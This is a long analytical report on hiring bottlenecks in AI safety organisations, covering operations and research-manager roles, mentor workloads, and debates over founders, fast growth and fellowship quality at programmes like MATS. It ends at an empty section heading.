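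In spring 2026, two career-changers who were trying to get into operations or organisation-building asked employers about this. They approached about 20 organisations and published findings from seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from field-building and governance groups. Several interviewees agreed with the think-tank manager. One described a senior professional with no AI safety experience who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. One interviewee thought research managers needed a background close to the research, while another thought they could learn enough within weeks and that seniority mattered more.

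If the optimists are right, employers are creating part of the shortage by rejecting people they could train. One applicant with more than twelve years of experience in building organisations reported being repeatedly rejected at the CV stage for lacking a background in AI safety. A single applicant can't know what other reasons the employers had, but the interviews also showed that organisations had no shared standard for these jobs. Some prioritised commitment to the mission and others professional skill, so they could judge the same person very differently.

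Success in this kind of work is also hard to prove. Researchers can share their papers, but a good operations manager's best work may be a conference that ran smoothly. An employer commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) advised applicants to demonstrate success at the job they want, but acknowledged that this can be especially hard for generalists. Employers rely on referrals instead, and the interviewees found most of their hires that way. They also said that AI-written applications had made open rounds less useful, because a polished answer no longer shows that the applicant can think clearly.

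The forum survey suggests that leaving a senior post empty is costly. On average, respondents valued filling a typical senior post at $1.45 million and their first choice at about $455,000 more than their second, so the second choice would still be worth about $1 million. An employer who accepts these figures should almost always appoint someone, unless the hiring round produced no acceptable second choice. For junior posts, the median value of a second choice was only $95,000, close to the cost of the hire. These amounts are only a rough guide, because some respondents found the questions confusing and a few very high answers pull up the averages.

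Low pay is another possible explanation. Of the 40 adverts in the hand count, 24 were for jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, where living costs are very high. Most didn't state a salary, but one offered $25 to $45 an hour, or about $52,000 to $94,000 a year. 80,000 Hours says field-building jobs typically pay less than technical ones, though many organisations match the private sector. At those that don't, experienced managers are scarce partly because the organisations lack money or are unwilling to spend it on people who aren't researchers.

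### How a missing head of operations can stop research hiring

80,000 Hours knows of an AI safety non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Suppose each new hire takes 60 hours of work, including the advert, tests, interviews, references, contract and perhaps a visa. Forty hires would then take 2,400 hours, more than most people work in a year. The organisation also needs a larger office, a salary policy and managers for the new teams.

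A head of operations would run all of this and hire others to help. Without one, the work falls to the director and the senior researchers, who are also the only people able to supervise newcomers. They can then hire fewer people and have less time for each. Hiring one good operations manager could ease what looks from outside like a shortage of research supervision. In that case operations is the binding limit on growth, even though the organisation has money and plenty of promising applicants for research posts.

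The problem can also get worse over time if nobody writes down how the organisation works. Hiring more people doesn't help much if each departure forces the remaining staff to start again. One person in the spring 2026 interviews joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to reconstruct the history by asking one former staff member after another.

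This limit applies mainly to organisations that are growing too large for a founder to run alone, so it probably doesn't affect the many tiny groups on McAleese's list. One interviewee, from a small, established research organisation, said that finding generalists wasn't among its main difficulties, because a referral had recently solved its last problem of this kind. Another interviewee, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the roles they fill in a year are close to AI safety operations. These accounts are compatible because an organisation notices the shortage only when it has a post to fill.

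One commenter suggested that small groups could share specialists, each paying for a day or two a week of an experienced finance or personnel manager. That would work well for hard ops, but it would help less if an organisation needs someone to decide which team should grow first.

### New ways into these jobs

Operations is harder than research to teach through a fellowship. A weak research project wastes some of a mentor's time, but a mishandled visa or payroll can do an organisation real harm. Field-builders say this risk makes employers reluctant to take on beginners. The newer programmes mostly avoid it by giving participants their own projects.

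The Astra Fellowship, which mainly trains researchers, had a field-building track with only two fellows in the first half of 2026. Zurek was one of them, and the analysis of job adverts came out of that track. The Generator Residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, has since replaced the track, so Astra did not include it in the round that began in September.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residency's first cohort, which spent June to August 2026 in Berkeley. Some residents served as chiefs of staff at new or growing organisations, which let those organisations try them out over a long period, as a research fellowship does. Others built a directory of job candidates for several organisations to share, or supported university groups. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton worked on Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for experienced professionals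 considering a move into AI safety.

Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within a year of finishing, so the results won't be clear until August 2027. Zurek's data include about 185 to 235 operations adverts a year, before any correction for general applications, so even if all 27 residents took operations jobs, they would fill only roughly one in eight.

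The first cohort of MATS's Founding and Field-Building track finished on 4 December, so it is too early to know what jobs its fellows will take.

More such programmes are likely. Kairos has raised $50 million, plans several new programmes and says that field-building efforts have shifted strongly towards generalists since April. The imbalance that Clay described in 2025 may therefore be shrinking, though this account comes from an organisation that called for the shift and now has money to carry it out.

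Training people in field-building doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship helps students build AI safety groups at their universities, but 80,000 Hours reports that most participants have gone on to pursue research, even though their experience suits them to field-building. Many of them study computer science, and research offers better pay and more recognition.

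The new programmes may also be aimed at the wrong people. The spring 2026 interviews found plenty of motivated juniors but a shortage of experienced managers. Someone running a department elsewhere, perhaps with children at school, can't easily move to Berkeley for three months to prove an interest in AI safety. A three-day workshop or a few hours with a careers adviser is more realistic, but it helps only if employers are willing to hire someone who is still learning the field.

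## First-hand accounts of research management

Research management is one of the jobs that an experienced manager from outside AI safety might be able to do. Research managers could also ease the shortage of senior researchers, because mentors who hand over planning, coaching and paperwork to them have more time for research questions. Most people who have described the job in detail worked at fellowships, and some were trying to attract applicants.

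### A manager's week

Cameron Holmes became a research manager at MATS in London at the start of 2025, after ten years as a technical product manager in finance. In *About my Job*, Holmes describes meeting each fellow for half an hour every week. Holmes asks how the fellow is doing, talks through the latest results, looks for weaknesses in the planned experiments and agrees goals for the next week. They also prepare for the fellow's meeting with the mentor by working out what the fellow is unsure about.

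Follow-up work takes about another hour per fellow, though this varies a lot from week to week. Holmes might comment on a draft paper, help with a job or grant application, or sort out a problem with computing or expenses.

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, writes in a recruiting post for MATS that each manager has about six fellows. Spending 90 minutes a week on each fellow takes nine hours of a 40-hour week. Much of the remaining time goes to work on MATS itself. Holmes organised talks and lab visits, set up a catering system, looked for new offices and contributed to grant applications. But Holmes mostly worked with fellows in their extensions, and newer fellows may need more help.

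Räuker and Futerman recorded more time per fellow at the ERA fellowship in Cambridge in 2023. Each week, the meeting took an hour, plus half an hour of preparation. Feedback, talks about ideas and careers, and chats in the office or on Slack added up to three hours more. The total for the eight weeks, plus work before and after the fellowship, was 15 to 43 hours per fellow.

Some of this time went into making plans realistic. One ERA fellow planned to use code from a software library, but the code didn't exist. Managers found that agreeing on goals every week helped catch assumptions like this early.

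Fellows want different things from a manager. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked on nuclear fusion before joining MATS, found that some wanted to discuss the details of their research, some needed help with scheduling, and others mainly needed someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive programme. Some of Holmes's fellows wanted little more than a weekly progress check.

Managers also have to criticise, which Holmes found difficult. A manager who is too supportive early on can let a fellow spend weeks on experiments that reveal nothing.

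### How mentors and managers divide the work

One MATS manager says that, by default, a mentor and fellow meet for half an hour each week and discuss only what the fellow has done and should do next. The manager helps with everything else, including career plans, conflicts with colleagues and poor sleep.

Managers also save mentors some work directly. They summarise meetings, leaving out anything sensitive, and help fellows prepare demonstrations of their results. Some also supervise research. Filan became a co-author on one fellow's paper, and Holmes felt stronger at supervising research than at managing projects.

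At some fellowships the manager's work starts long before the fellows arrive. ERA accepted people without mentors, so its managers helped them improve their proposals and then found them mentors. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists duties that include grading applications, interviewing candidates, recruiting supervisors, matching them with fellows and running events. By contrast, Pivotal Research describes its managers' weekly support as helping fellows define projects, remove obstacles and plan careers.

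The number of people each manager supports varies a lot. GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* makes one manager solely responsible for about 15 fellows. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, an April 2026 listing for a part-time job in London, gives a range of 8 to 14 people. One manager on MARS, a part-time programme that is mostly remote after a first week in Cambridge, supported six groups at once.

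| Programme | People supported by one manager |
|---|---|
| MATS, according to Filan | About 6 fellows |
| MATS, from the size of its teams | 5 to 21 fellows |
| London governance job, part-time | 8 to 14 fellows |
| GovAI | About 15 fellows |
| MARS | 6 groups, or 12 to 24 participants |

The second row comes from MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026), which says that a senior manager starts with three or four managers and that such a team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. Supporting 15 fellows would take a manager 22.5 hours a week at Holmes's 90 minutes each, which is feasible, but 67.5 hours at ERA's upper figure of 4.5 hours each. A manager with 15 fellows can therefore give intensive help to only a few of them.

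Senior managers also need time for the managers they supervise. Holmes met each of them weekly, advised on difficult situations with fellows or mentors, and ran a weekly session where the London team discussed anonymised cases. To make time for this, Holmes took on half as many fellows as before. MATS also expects its senior managers to monitor feedback from fellows and mentors, check that fellows reach their milestones and warn the research director about projects at risk.

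If each manager has six fellows, a cohort of 120 needs 20 managers and five to seven senior managers, not counting fellows from earlier cohorts who are still in their extensions.

### One mentor with and without a manager

Suppose a mentor has four hours a week and spends one with each fellow. In a typical hour, they spend 30 minutes on results and the next experiments, 10 on planning, 15 on drafts and 5 on career advice. If a manager takes over everything except the discussion of results and experiments, the mentor needs 30 minutes for each fellow, plus perhaps 5 to read the manager's notes. The manager spends 90 minutes a week on each fellow, as Holmes did.

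| | No manager | Manager, same number of fellows | Manager, more fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mentor's time per week | 4 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Manager's time per week | None | 6 hours | 9 hours |

The mentor can take two more fellows without cutting anyone's research discussion. In the growth model above, a similar increase, from two trainees per mentor to three, would raise yearly growth from 15 to about 21 per cent. Alternatively, the mentor can keep four fellows and gain 1 hour 40 minutes for other work. That takes six hours of the manager's time, but the fellows also get more help than the mentor gave them.

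The result depends heavily on who reads the drafts. A manager can point out that an introduction is confusing, but may not notice that an experiment fails to support the paper's main claim. If the mentor still has to spend 15 minutes a week on each fellow's drafts, each fellow takes 50 minutes of the mentor's time in total, and four hours is enough for only four fellows. The manager then saves the mentor 40 minutes a week, but the mentor can't take on another fellow.

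A bad manager can also waste researchers' time. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager whose team had to write down their goals every morning, report on them every evening and make slides for their weekly meetings. If each message takes ten minutes and the slides take an hour, every researcher loses 2 hours 40 minutes a week. The account recommends fewer meetings and more trust.

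### How much managers help

According to Filan, MATS fellows estimate on average that research management helps them get 18 per cent more done during the programme. At that rate, a manager with six fellows would be worth about as much as one extra fellow. Filan calls it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers can be interpreted this way. Gratitude may inflate the estimate, as it may inflate alumni's judgements of the whole programme. In a comment on the recruiting post, a fellow whom Heninger had managed estimated a gain of more than 100 per cent.

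Even a smaller benefit could justify the cost of a research manager. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley. A fellow's stipend and full computing budget come to about $269,000 over a year, before housing and meals. A manager on $155,000 with six fellows would need to raise their output by only about 10 per cent to match the output from spending the same money on more fellows, who would also need mentors.

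At ERA, most fellows who answered an anonymous survey rated research management highly, but some found it much more valuable than others did. Räuker and Futerman thought this depended on how available the mentor was, how much the manager knew about the subject and how much support the fellow needed. Most fellows got more from discussing the substance of their research with their mentor than with their manager. Some also thought their managers were too junior.

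Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar projects with and without a manager. MATS could run one by giving half of a cohort a manager from the first week and the other half only practical support until the midpoint. It already uses double-blind reviews of fellows' work to decide on extensions, so reviewers could compare the two groups without knowing who had a manager. Mentors would also have to record their hours, because a manager might improve the research without saving the mentor any time.

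Even without an experiment, MATS could check whether fellows do worse when their manager has 15 fellows rather than six, since its managers have such different numbers of fellows. But the fellows who need the most help may go to the managers with the fewest fellows, which would make small groups look less effective than they are.

### Claims that managers are scarce

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours reported Ryan Kidd's view that research management is a substantial bottleneck in technical AI safety. The job requires some knowledge of the research, good interpersonal skills and management experience, and people who care about AI safety often prefer to do research themselves. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that finding a great people manager with enough research experience is like trying to "hit two bullseyes".

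Kidd knows many employers, but MATS is a large employer of research managers, and much of what others have written about the shortage repeats his view. The manager of the six MARS groups cites Kidd, and *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* cites the 80,000 Hours article. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also calls research managers particularly hard to find, but it gives no figures, and Kidd commented on a draft. These accounts provide little independent evidence of a shortage.

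The job adverts show demand but not how hard the posts are to fill. MATS advertised for senior managers in March 2026 and for managers in October. It accepts applications for later cohorts on a rolling basis. Kidd said MATS had doubled in size every year, and a programme growing that fast must keep hiring even if it finds good people easily. One MATS manager got an offer three months after an unsuccessful application, which suggests MATS had at least one suitable person in reserve.

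Figures on how long research manager posts stay open would be much more useful, but no employer seems to have published any. A jobs site recently reposted the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's advertisement for a *Research Manager, AI Safety*, but that could mean a long search, a second vacancy or a routine renewal. Employers could settle the matter by publishing how many applicants met their standard, how many turned down an offer and how long each search took.

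Pay and job security may explain some of the difficulty in hiring. In 2024, Pivotal Research offered £42,000 a year for a job lasting until March 2025, with a possible extension. The part-time London job from April 2026 was also fixed-term, with a full-time equivalent salary of £58,500 to £70,000. MATS now pays £85,000 to £130,000 in London. An experienced manager with a permanent job elsewhere has little reason to accept either of the first two offers, so employers offering those terms could struggle to hire even if there were plenty of suitable people.

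### Anthropic's interpretability team

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team considered managers its most important hire. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the team had 17 people and had hired ten in 2023, and estimated that perhaps 50 people worldwide worked full-time on the same kind of interpretability. The team had found it hard to fill the management post. It wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its agenda.

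The MATS author who replied that one manager makes room for five to ten researchers also credited the manager with about half of those researchers' output. That would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 other employees, but only if the organisation couldn't have hired the researchers without the manager and can find them once the manager arrives. At five to ten researchers per manager, a team of 17 needs two to four managers, so hiring one or two good managers could have ended the shortage.

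The team has since stopped advertising for managers. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an undated page that describes work from 2025, invites expressions of interest but says that there are no open management posts. The team was still hiring research engineers and scientists. It may have hired enough managers or promoted its own researchers, but either way the 2024 statement is not evidence of a current shortage there.

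Anthropic still values the research manager role highly, listing a salary of $340,000 to $425,000. The manager works with a research lead who has no management duties. The manager handles hiring, performance, careers and the execution of the team's plans, and the two share decisions about direction. Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way, though Anthropic still asks for a technical background and at least two to five years of experience managing technical teams.

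### Whether managers need a research background

Clay argued that AI safety training favours researchers too heavily, and compared two imaginary applicants for a senior management job. The first took part in MATS, became a safety researcher and was then promoted to research manager. The second has a business degree from a competitive school, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would consider the first more committed to the mission, even if the second had pledged 10 per cent of their income to charity or started a local AI safety group.

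The experienced hirer who had disputed Clay's reading of the forum survey would also choose the first applicant if forced to decide on this information alone, but for a different reason. The hirer had trained researchers to be adequate people managers, but didn't think the second applicant could gain enough technical understanding to set priorities well. The hirer added that managers at technology companies often have technical degrees.

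A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, saying that an organisation can teach people leadership on the job by giving them honest feedback and gradually larger responsibilities. Learning mathematics can take years of full-time study, which few employers can support. The mathematician had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out.

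One failed course is weak evidence, and a research manager may not need to do the mathematics. Holmes found that asking about priorities, collaboration and uncertainties could help a fellow even when Holmes didn't understand the project in depth. Holmes still thinks a manager needs to know the field broadly and understand where each project fits. 80,000 Hours goes further and recommends the job to project managers, people managers and executive coaches who aren't great researchers.

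MATS's documents differ on whether research managers need a technical background. The recruiting post with Filan's account says they do, and that many have advanced degrees in subjects like physics or computer science. In its October 2026 advert, MATS accepts a first degree in the social sciences and two to five years of experience in areas such as project management, policy or mentoring. For senior managers, it wants at least three years of management and two years in a technical industry.

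Much of this disagreement comes from using one job title for different jobs. At a fellowship, the mentor decides whether an experiment is worth running, so Clay's second applicant could manage well there with some knowledge of AI safety. A manager who decides which of three projects gets more staff needs to understand all three. The hirer's objection is strong in that case, unless a research lead shares the decision.

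The two applicants are also extremes. Holmes had a degree in aerospace engineering and long experience managing technical products, but hadn't been a safety researcher. People with this background may be the best candidates from outside, because they already know how to manage technical work and hiring them doesn't take anyone away from safety research.

Promoting a researcher to manager does take them away from research, but little is lost if they didn't want to do research anyway. Filan, for example, did a doctorate in AI at Berkeley before deciding against a research career. The MARS manager suggests also recruiting researchers who have published a first-author paper but haven't found a full-time job. In three months as a manager, they could see how five research groups work, which would take more than a year as a participant. However, they would make little progress on their own research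 in that time, and the fellowship would need a new manager whenever one of them returned to research.

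## The dispute over founders and fast growth

Managers and operations staff help existing organisations grow, but new ones need founders. In November 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field holds itself back by valuing researchers above founders and field-builders. He called the post "hot takes" and acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder. Researchers and other field-builders disputed much of it in the comments, and neither side had much data.

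### Kidd's case for founders

A researcher who joins an organisation adds one person's research, while someone who starts a training programme can add dozens of researchers. Kidd argues that the field needs this multiplying effect to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, and that its growth is limited mainly by a shortage of training programmes and founders.

Kidd thinks founders are scarce partly because people who take catastrophic AI risks seriously tend to be sceptical, cautious and interested in theory, while founders have to take risks, win over investors and release unfinished products. Research jobs also tend to bring more status, higher pay, and better access to offices and advisers than founding an organisation does. He traces this to the effective altruism and rationalist movements, which popularised AI safety. Their founders were mostly academics and individual technology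 workers, and both movements admire original ideas more than the ability to build an organisation.

Kidd also blames grantmakers. He says they have limited the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, and that this makes people doubt anyone will fund an ambitious project. He gives no examples, and he accepts that this caution is sometimes right. The complaint may be out of date, since Coefficient Giving has now made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to a new organisation.

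Several readers agreed about status. The head of Redwood Research wrote that low prestige makes it harder for MATS to hire. Another field-builder knew quite a few competent people who had lost interest in AI safety, and saw a double standard: the field welcomes people who do research because they enjoy it, but expects people who build organisations to prove their commitment by accepting low status. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, thought that founding an organisation already carried high status, at least once the organisation had some momentum.

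### Whether the field needs more organisations

The longest objections came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. He argued that anyone who just wants a bigger field should join a large employer like Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people and help recruit more. He wasn't recommending this, because he thinks the result would often be bad for the world. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field's growth by starting a research organisation or training programme.

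Habryka's claim is truer of some employers than others. Some large organisations told MATS that internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring, and many lacked senior people to supervise newcomers. A new organisation avoids the headcount rules but still needs senior staff.

Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that founders should work on neglected problems, not start a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability lab. The commenter worried that incubators, which help people start organisations, and asking funders for feedback would both push founders towards fashionable ideas. Kidd replied that only three or four evaluations organisations were of a decent size, too few to examine many fast-changing models for every kind of danger. He also said that many founders and funders have lists of projects they wish someone would start.

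Both sides could be right. A second team testing models for biological risks may find dangers that the first one missed, even though its work doesn't address other problems that no one has noticed.

### Founders without a market to correct them

Habryka thinks founders of AI safety non-profits need their own understanding of the field's central problems, because a non-profit can do useless work for years if its funder likes the work, whereas a business whose product nobody wants will eventually run out of money. In his view, founders should develop and demonstrate this understanding by writing publicly or working under someone who has it.

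One commenter thought that funders, AI companies and the opinions of people in the San Francisco Bay Area take the place of the market, so a founder who mainly wants to build something large will tend to do work that AI companies like. The commenter had more faith in "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and start a team because they can't do it all themselves.

Nanda recommended gaining some experience in the field before founding an organisation, because founders constantly make hard judgements without a mentor and may never get clear evidence that they were wrong. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked about Apollo Research, which grew out of MATS. Someone pointed to its chief operating officer's experience, but that seems to have been outside AI safety, so Apollo may be a counterexample.

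Kidd replied that people learn founding best by doing it. He reminded Nanda that when MATS first approached him about mentoring, Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience, yet he became one of the field's most influential mentors. But mentoring a few fellows is much less risky than starting an organisation, because a programme can choose not to invite a poor mentor back.

Kidd agrees that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but he thinks founders can succeed without research skills in field-building, advocacy and products. He says the best field-building organisations came from people who had done similar work before, such as running a university group. Habryka disagrees, and thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher. If Habryka is right, the experienced managers that many organisations want to hire from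 outside could run a programme smoothly but would be poor at deciding what it should teach.

Kidd also hopes that investors' money will help founders find good ideas. One reader objected that few AI safety ideas can attract investors, so founders may waste their effort on ideas that sound good but don't help. In another discussion, the field-builder Covarrubias argued that if the field has enough capital, competent founders working on important problems can get money from AI safety funders without waiting for the market. But they would probably earn less than the founder of a highly valued start-up.

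Another objection is that backing bold founders is riskier for a philanthropist than for an investor. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups, 19 fail and one returns $50 million. The investor makes a profit of $30 million, so it pays to back bold founders. A philanthropist also has to count harm to the world. If one of the 19 failures does $50 million worth of harm, the same 20 bets lose $20 million overall.

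Kidd thinks such harm is rare because AI companies already put so much effort into advancing the technology that one small start-up changes little. He makes exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for an advocacy group that damages the cause's reputation. Habryka expects a more ordinary kind of harm, in which young founders often end up selling AI companies practice tasks for training their models, work only loosely connected to safety. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations promoting it. Habryka replied that this business had only recently become very profitable and that many more would follow within one or two years, so late 2027 would be a good time to count again.

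### The 2022 argument against mass recruitment

The dispute dates back to at least 2022, when an influential memo argued against building a mass movement around AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) answered three common criticisms: that programmes trained more people than the field could employ, that some of those people would advance AI capabilities, and that naive newcomers would weaken the field's reasoning.

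On jobs, he replied that alumni had already started three teams or organisations that could employ others, and that he expected more funders to enter the field. Funding has grown a great deal since then, but fellowships still train more people than there are openings for.

To protect the field's reasoning, MATS had fellows explain in a research plan what danger they were addressing and how their project would help. It also housed people from different streams together so they would hear opposing views.

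On capabilities, Kidd pointed out that only 10 per cent of fellows were undergraduates and that most of the cohort would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also deliberately put up barriers by paying much less than an industry internship, asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety and requiring knowledge equivalent to an introductory course.

MATS has since removed at least one of these barriers. A participant in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts remembers having to take a safety course before the first but not before the second, and MATS now admits people with no background in the field. Its 2023 answer is therefore weaker evidence about the people it recruits today.

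### Whether selection can protect quality

Kidd wrote in 2025 that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that fellowships and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, that forums can hide weak posts, and that funders can slow growth as a last resort. He added that most smart people work outside AI safety, so the field could grow without getting worse.

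Habryka replied that selection gets harder when more people want to get in. Some applicants learn what selectors look for and imitate it, and rejected people may become hostile to the field or try to change its standards. In a hypothetical fellowship with 2,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable, a test that passes 80 per cent of suitable people and 5 per cent of the others would pass 80 suitable people and 95 unsuitable ones.

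| Applicants | Suitable people who pass | Others who pass | Suitable share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80 | 95 | 46% |
| 6,000, with no more suitable people | 80 | 295 | 21% |
| 6,000, and the others become twice as likely to pass | 80 | 590 | 12% |

The fellowship can add an interview to find the 80 suitable people, but it then has to interview 670 people instead of 175. Another commenter made the same point about the extra interviews, and added that stricter initial screening would reject more good candidates. The example is deliberately pessimistic, since wider recruitment would normally bring in some suitable people too.

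Kidd said he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards. His experience addresses the worry about hostile applicants better than the worry about imitation, which selectors might not notice. One field-builder observed that investment banks and trading firms still seem to hire well, even though they attract many people who game the hiring process. But a trading firm soon finds out whether a new trader makes money, while an AI safety organisation may not know for years whether someone's research helped.

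### How fast newcomers can learn the field

Even well-chosen newcomers need time to learn how researchers in the field think. A critic of Kidd's post compared fast growth to "Eternal September" on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. New students joined Usenet every September and gradually learned its customs. After public access in 1993, newcomers arrived all year, faster than regular users could teach them.

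The effect depends on the growth rate. This table assumes steady growth and ignores people who leave.

| Yearly growth | Share who joined in the past year | Existing members per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, Kidd's estimate for working researchers | 20% | 4.0 |
| 33%, tenfold in eight years | 25% | 3.0 |
| 78%, a hundredfold in eight years | 44% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.0 |

The current growth rate is close to the rate needed for tenfold growth, so the objection applies mainly to the upper end of Kidd's range. If the workforce grew by 78 per cent a year, many newcomers would have to learn from people who had only just arrived.

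Kidd also replies that growth can do good even if it lowers the average quality of researchers. If 100 researchers each produce 10 units of useful work a year and 100 newcomers join who each produce 4, the average falls from 10 to 7 but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. Total output would fall only if the newcomers reduced the original researchers' output by more than 40 per cent, for example by taking up their time. The critic suspected that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable research and that they prefer a field with a high concentration of talent. If so, losing a handful of them could outweigh the work of many newcomers.

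### The quarrel over MATS cohorts

Kidd replied to Habryka that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. He said that mentors' ratings of fellows, scores on the CodeSignal coding test and job placements had all consistently improved, though he had no graphs ready. Habryka found it "very very obvious" that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that half the fellows couldn't explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience.

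MATS's internal data support only part of Kidd's claim. Mentors' ratings of fellows have barely changed since summer 2024, so any clear improvement must have come earlier. CodeSignal scores hardly predicted those ratings. Kidd also cited MATS's falling acceptance rate, but more applicants do not necessarily mean better fellows, and he agreed that the rate proved nothing by itself.

Habryka's figure of one half is an impression, and the person who attended in both 2023 and 2025 gives a more moderate account. They said that some fellows in 2025 seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but that most were very concerned about it. They guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer deeply impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones. Such a cohort could have a higher average and still produce fewer outstanding researchers.

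Kidd and Habryka are also measuring different things. Kidd said that more and more mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research and less about what they know of AI safety strategy. A fellow who runs excellent experiments but has no view on how AI could cause a catastrophe would get a high rating from such a mentor and a low one from Habryka. The mix of mentors has shifted from theoretical work towards experiments, so a rating of 7 in 2025 may reflect different skills from a 7 in 2022.

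Larger cohorts can also lower the share of a certain kind of person without reducing their number. In an invented example, if 15 of 30 fellows in an early cohort understood the risks deeply and 25 of 98 do now, the share has fallen from 50 to 26 per cent but the number has risen. Kidd reports this pattern for Connectors, who open new research agendas. One reader suggested that the share fell because the first cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom have already taken part.

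How much this matters depends on what fellows do next. Someone building software for alignment experiments doesn't need a theory of how AI might take over, and one commenter argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. Habryka expects people who don't care deeply about the risk to move into the best-paid or most prestigious work, which is usually at AI companies. Those later career choices are a stronger reason to care about fellows' motivation than any effect it has on a three-month project.

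The incentives in a fellowship may also discourage deep thinking. A MATS mentor at a recent poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor said fellows' careers benefit most from results that others can easily judge, even if their mentor would prefer them to spend three months thinking. For a later cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the time thinking.

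MATS could settle much of the dispute by comparing ratings from mentors who took part in several cohorts, which would remove the effect of new mentors with different tastes. It could also test fellows at the start and end of each programme by asking them to explain the main arguments about AI risk without internet access. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which cohort they came from. Past cohorts can no longer take such a test, so it could only compare cohorts from now on.

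### Recruits who advance AI capabilities

A harsher critic argued that people overestimate multiplier effects because recruits move from the important problems to easier, useless ones. The critic said that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, both of whom did important research, and that a committee including experts in their field had advised on the decision. The critic later described the original comment as low-effort and called MATS impressively well run, but still thought that most of the field was working on the wrong things.

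Some recruits make the problem worse. One commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops for computer scientists between 2018 and 2020. The person the commenter most clearly influenced was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, this participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there in 2025. The commenter thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm, but warned that recruiters know little about the people whose careers they change.

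Kidd estimated that about 2 per cent of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. Another estimate from MATS is that one alumnus works on capabilities for every eight who work on safety, which would be 10 per cent of alumni if 80 per cent work on safety. The estimates could both be right if most of the alumni who work on capabilities do so outside the frontier companies.

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS estimated that one extra safety researcher does enough good to cancel the harm done by 5 to 10 extra capabilities researchers. Even if 10 per cent of alumni worked on capabilities, they would then cancel the good done by only 1 or 2 per cent of alumni in safety. But the argument relied partly on the claim that most capabilities researchers do fairly pointless work, such as generating images, so it is much weaker for someone who improves OpenAI's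 main models.

The harder cases are the 22 per cent of all alumni whom Kidd put in safety jobs at for-profit companies. Habryka thinks such work has hardly reduced the danger and that employment at AI companies has pressured many researchers to understate it. Kidd considers the work valuable and wants more of it. If these jobs did no good, the share of alumni doing useful safety work would fall from 80 to 58 per cent. If they did harm, up to 32 per cent of alumni would be making things worse. Better career data can't resolve the disagreement, because Kidd and Habryka would interpret the same job differently.

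Founders can have the same unintended effect on a larger scale. Concern about AI risk helped inspire the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people argue that anyone who credits field-building with the researchers it recruited should also blame it for these companies. Others reply that field-building produced most of the people who now study AI risk, and that the world would have had less warning without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without field-building, so this history can't show whether the next hundred recruits will help.

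### How many new organisations survive

McAleese's corrected technical table lists 67 active organisations, about 30 of which started after 2022, or roughly ten new technical groups a year. A field-builder who reviewed public evidence on hiring in spring 2026 guessed that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations of all kinds each year, that somewhat fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much impact.

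Nobody seems to have published a survival rate. Three groups in McAleese's technical table closed in 2024. That would be a low closure rate for young organisations, but the table may miss some closures because he compiled it in 2025, when a group that had opened in 2023 and closed six months later would have left little trace.

There is also no solid evidence that potential founders are scarce. Kidd says that about 10 per cent of MATS alumni have founded something, although he had done little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each programme and offering to chat. He also says that the incubator Catalyze Impact has received many applications from researchers. Many people evidently want to start organisations, so the shortage may be of good founders, or of the money and advice they need. No incubator seems to have reported how many more applicants it would have backed with more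 capacity.

### What a multiplier claim has to show

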